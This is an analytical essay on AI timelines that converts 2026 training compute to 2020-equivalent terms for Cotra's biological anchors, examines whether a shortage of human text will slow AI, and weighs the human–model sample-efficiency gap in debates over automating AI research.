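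When John Crox put the corrected growth rates into the 2023 model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. This change is only weak evidence about the lifetime anchor, which had a small weight in the model. Alexander notes that a forecast using only the neural network hypothesis with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same result as all six hypotheses combined.

A common estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that roughly agree: a halving every eight months, from Epoch AI; about threefold a year, from Gundlach and colleagues; and about fourfold a year, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI has also used statistics to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, by comparing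 the capabilities of leading models with the computation used to train each.

Direct experiments have found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

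There are two reasons to expect faster progress in leading models than in Patel and Han's experiment. First, the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Second, the experiment covered only pretraining. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining results, but reinforcement learning raised their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

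### Converting 2026 models to 2020 methods

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN adds that this includes reinforcement learning. Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

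By Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation, 10²⁶ FLOP equals 100 human lifetimes. But Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to account for six years of progress since then. If methods improved threefold a year, the adjustment multiplies 10²⁶ FLOP by 3⁶, or 729, giving about 7 × 10²⁸, though the result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Estimate of progress | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms |
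|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, model designs only | 3.7 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra, 30% a year | 4.8 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| AlexNet study, halving every 16 months | 23 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Patel and Han, designs and data | 44 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, halving every 8 months | 512 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Gundlach and colleagues, threefold a year | 729 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Amodei, fourfold a year | 4,096 | 4 × 10²⁹ |

Progress of 1.5-fold a year is enough to pass the anchor's original median of 10²⁷ FLOP, and 2.2-fold a year is enough to pass the revised median. The rates usually quoted for leading models are well above both. Some individual models may still fall short, because these figures are upper limits for models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

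The conversion also treats every improvement as a reduction in the computation needed. That makes sense when a new method reaches an old result with less computation, but it makes less sense for reinforcement learning, which may have produced abilities that a 2020 model would not have gained from any amount of extra pretraining.

If the anchor's median were the true requirement, developers could already train transformative AI. No model has yet changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but this is only mild evidence against the anchor, because economic effects take time to appear and Cotra gave even odds that the requirement would exceed the median. With a spread of five orders of magnitude, 7 × 10²⁸ is less than half a standard deviation above the original median.

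Transformative AI in the next few years would not prove the lifetime anchor right, because it would also fit the short-horizon neural network hypothesis, to which Cotra gave four times as much weight. That hypothesis has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, about 140 times the converted figure for 2026. Effective computation would increase that much in roughly two years if it kept growing 10.7-fold a year.

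## Using the gap to judge whether a shortage of data will slow AI

The best-known forecast of when developers will run out of text is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which Epoch AI revised in 2024. It estimates how much usable text people have put on the public web, projects how fast training datasets will grow, and finds the year when the datasets will be as large as the supply.

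### How much text there is

The estimate starts with Google's index, which has about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues work with ranges instead of single values and get a median of 510 trillion tokens. Much of this text is too poor to train on, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of it after removing duplicates. But a model can train on the same text several times, which makes the effective supply up to five times as large. After both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

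Between 2010 and 2024, the datasets used for language models grew about 2.4-fold a year, and by 2024 the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with Epoch's median date of 2028. Epoch also projected the date from the growth of computation, and the two projections together give an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Because the datasets grow so fast, the size of the stock has fairly little effect on the date. Ten times as much text would postpone the shortage by only 2.6 years.

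The date when the stock of text runs out depends more on how developers train their models. *Compute-optimal training* divides a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to get the best result, and it takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often *overtrain*, which means using a smaller model and more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about ten times the optimal number of tokens. Epoch calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, but only until 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold.

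The original 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It used an estimate of only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, on the assumption that about half of such text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that models learn well from repeated text multiplied it by another two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate to 100 to 250 trillion, close to the current figure.

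### Whether the shortage has arrived

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are still around 40 trillion tokens, though outside estimates for 2026 run to hundreds of trillions. Training compute provides a rough check on these estimates. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a compute-optimal model would train on about 18 trillion tokens, a model overtrained tenfold on 58 trillion, and one overtrained a hundredfold on 180 trillion. Only heavy overtraining would bring these models near Epoch's estimate of the stock of human text. The whole stock would be enough for a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times 10²⁶. Some training tokens are also machine-written, so they do not use up human text.

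A shortage of useful text should also slow progress in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the *loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

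The slow period is consistent with a data shortage, and the fast one suggests that OpenAI found a way around it. Both readings are tentative because the test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The loss figures also don't show whether the improvement came from more data, better data, larger models or better methods.

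### A supply for more than a million people

Epoch's calculation does not use an estimate of how much data a person learns from. Epoch mentions data efficiency as one of three kinds of innovation that could keep progress going after 2030, along with synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data, such as images. It expects such efforts to succeed as spending on them rises.

The human comparison shows how much room there is for this. At Patel's round figure of 200 million tokens per person by adulthood, 300 trillion tokens is as much as 1.5 million people take in (1.2 million if the 200 million are words, at 0.8 words per token). A model that needed 100 times as much text as a person would still use less than a ten-thousandth of the stock. So the supply is a limit only for models that learn roughly as they do now.

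People learn from much less data than language models do, but this does not show developers how to build models that can do the same. A model may also lack examples of a particular job, however much general text it was trained on.

### What a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so one way to save data is to train a bigger model. The standard formula for how much this helps is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

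loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to training results.

Computation is proportional to N × D, so at a fixed amount of computation a 1 percent larger model must train on about 1 percent less data. At the best split, the gain from one change exactly offsets the cost of the other:

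a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is then b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model the parameter term disappears. To reach the same loss, it needs a smaller number of tokens, D′, such that:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 to about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives 7.1. Using an infinitely large model instead of a compute-optimal one therefore cuts the data needed by only a factor of seven to nine, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

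The saving is larger if the original model is overtrained, because an overtrained model is too small for its data. According to Patel and Han, leading models are up to 100 times overtrained. The table extends the derivation to overtrained models, using both sets of constants.

| Original model | Data saved by a model 20 times larger | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 4 to 5 times | 7 to 9 times |
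| Overtrained 10-fold | 12 to 15 times | 27 to 40 times |
| Overtrained 100-fold | 60 to 90 times | 150 to 300 times |

A brain is about twenty times larger than a leading model, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter and the model has the 5 trillion parameters that Patel guesses. The brain is 15 times larger in the 2026 reply to Byrnes, which uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured model size. According to that reply, evolution could give an animal a bigger brain but not a much longer childhood, so brains ended up with enormous numbers of connections and very little data. An engineer with a fixed amount of computation would choose a smaller network and train it on more data.

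If the scaling law holds, size explains only a small part of the gap. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens sees about 380,000 times as much data as a human is exposed to. Dividing that ratio by 300, the largest saving in the table, still leaves more than 1,000. Patel concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve.

But nobody has tested the law near these conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. A brain with 100 trillion parameters and 250 million tokens would have about eight million times fewer tokens per parameter than a compute-optimal model. The law assumes that the effects of parameters and data add together, which is a guess at that ratio.

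The law also describes only how well a model predicts text. It implies that an infinitely large model trained on one person's words would predict about as well as a compute-optimal model trained on 2 billion tokens. The compute-optimal model would have around 100 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. As Gwern has argued, people may be no better than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, even though they reason far better. So the calculation does not rule out that a very large model trained on little data could reason well even if it predicts text poorly.

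Gwern proposes trying something like this in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. The model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, but train on only about 100 million words. Very large updates to its parameters would keep it from settling into memorising the text, and might push it towards more general solutions. This is speculative, and Gwern points out that nobody knows at what size models stop becoming more efficient with data. Byrnes accepts that the brain-size explanation is coherent but thinks it is wrong, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

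### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get by with less data is to train on the same text more than once. For up to four passes, this works almost as well as using new text each time, but the benefit fades with further passes.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) explores how well a developer with unlimited computation could do with a fixed dataset. Its main experiments use 200 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. Repeating the text more often and enlarging the model eventually made results worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. A penalty on large parameters, about 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. The researchers projected that training with all these measures would need about a fifth as much data as their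 baseline. A single smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of combining models.

In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, the method mentioned earlier in which a model writes new documents related to those it already has. According to the 2026 reply to Byrnes, the model learns from pairs of documents on similar subjects by writing one from the other. Its new documents often keep the subject but change the angle or genre. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens, and it did better than repetition. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, getting 60 percent of the improvement from 20 times as much text is like having six times as much.

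In 2026 Lee and colleagues went further and used no human text in the first stage of training. They instead trained a model on artificial patterns made of grids of cells that change according to hidden rules. This prepared the model for ordinary text better than training on ten times as many tokens of web pages did, and it made later training up to 1.6 times as fast.

These savings probably overlap, but even if they multiplied, the total would be only about 50-fold, far smaller than the gap of tens or hundreds of thousands. That would still postpone a shortage considerably, since datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would take four and a half years to use up 50 times as much text. Developers can therefore keep ahead of the shortage for some time even if their models learn far less efficiently than people. The main uncertainty is whether the methods work as well in the largest models, and Patel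 and Han leave open how far synthetic data can expand a dataset without making the model worse.

### What the gap implies about timelines

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gap as a sign that we are not close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as a person. The argument, as the 2026 reply to Byrnes summarises it, is that nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes also believes that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but expects AGI to need little computation once someone finds it. The two views are compatible, because neither the size of the gap nor the computation needed to close it indicates when the discovery will come. Another participant in the discussion adds that developers could scale up a new method within a year of its invention, much as they adopted reinforcement learning on checkable tasks during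 2025.

In June 2026 Patel accepted that the gap was real but doubted that it would stop AI companies from automating common office work. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A billion dollars of training spread over a billion sessions comes to a dollar per session. The argument is weaker for jobs that regularly involve new problems, and Patel would have bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Patel wrote that the companies planned to handle such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers work out how models could learn from less data. Patel left open whether models that learn inefficiently could solve that problem.

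In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published by November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The forecast changed mainly because of mathematics, where an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that much AI research resembles the mathematics that models do best, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and researchers can measure whether a change worked.

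None of this required the sample efficiency gap to shrink. Patel now thinks models can automate AI research despite the gap. But success on well-defined problems may not extend to inventing a new kind of learning. Ord has argued that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies care about whether a method works, and that deep learning has advanced without much new theory. This reply is good only if the missing method is a combination of existing ideas, whereas Byrnes thinks it is fundamentally different.

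Another objection comes from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into data and tests that a model cannot cheat. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that improvements in pretraining data have come mostly from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But this evidence is about pretraining. Patel's own June essay stressed that teaching a model each professional skill took hundreds of specialists, and better filtering will not replace them.

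Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that automated researchers could get round this problem by first using digital tasks to develop a learning method at least as efficient as the human one. AI companies would collect examples of most real jobs only after that, when they would need far fewer. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of this burst of research progress, though companies might refuse to share their data.

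The plan works only if a method developed on digital tasks also works on other tasks. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both. Human learning likewise evolved for hunting but also works for physics. These examples are encouraging, but they are all successes. Knowing how often promising methods have failed to transfer would be more informative.

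Forethought expects data problems to delay progress. Current models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, there will be no such pages, and a model that learns inefficiently will understand its own invention less well. Improving training data will also become harder once models surpass the experts who now supply it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the period of rapid progress more than twice as long, because it thinks they would slow each step by about the same proportion.

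A larger delay could come before that period begins. Forethought accepts that automating AI research may require specially made data for many parts of the job, since skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run.
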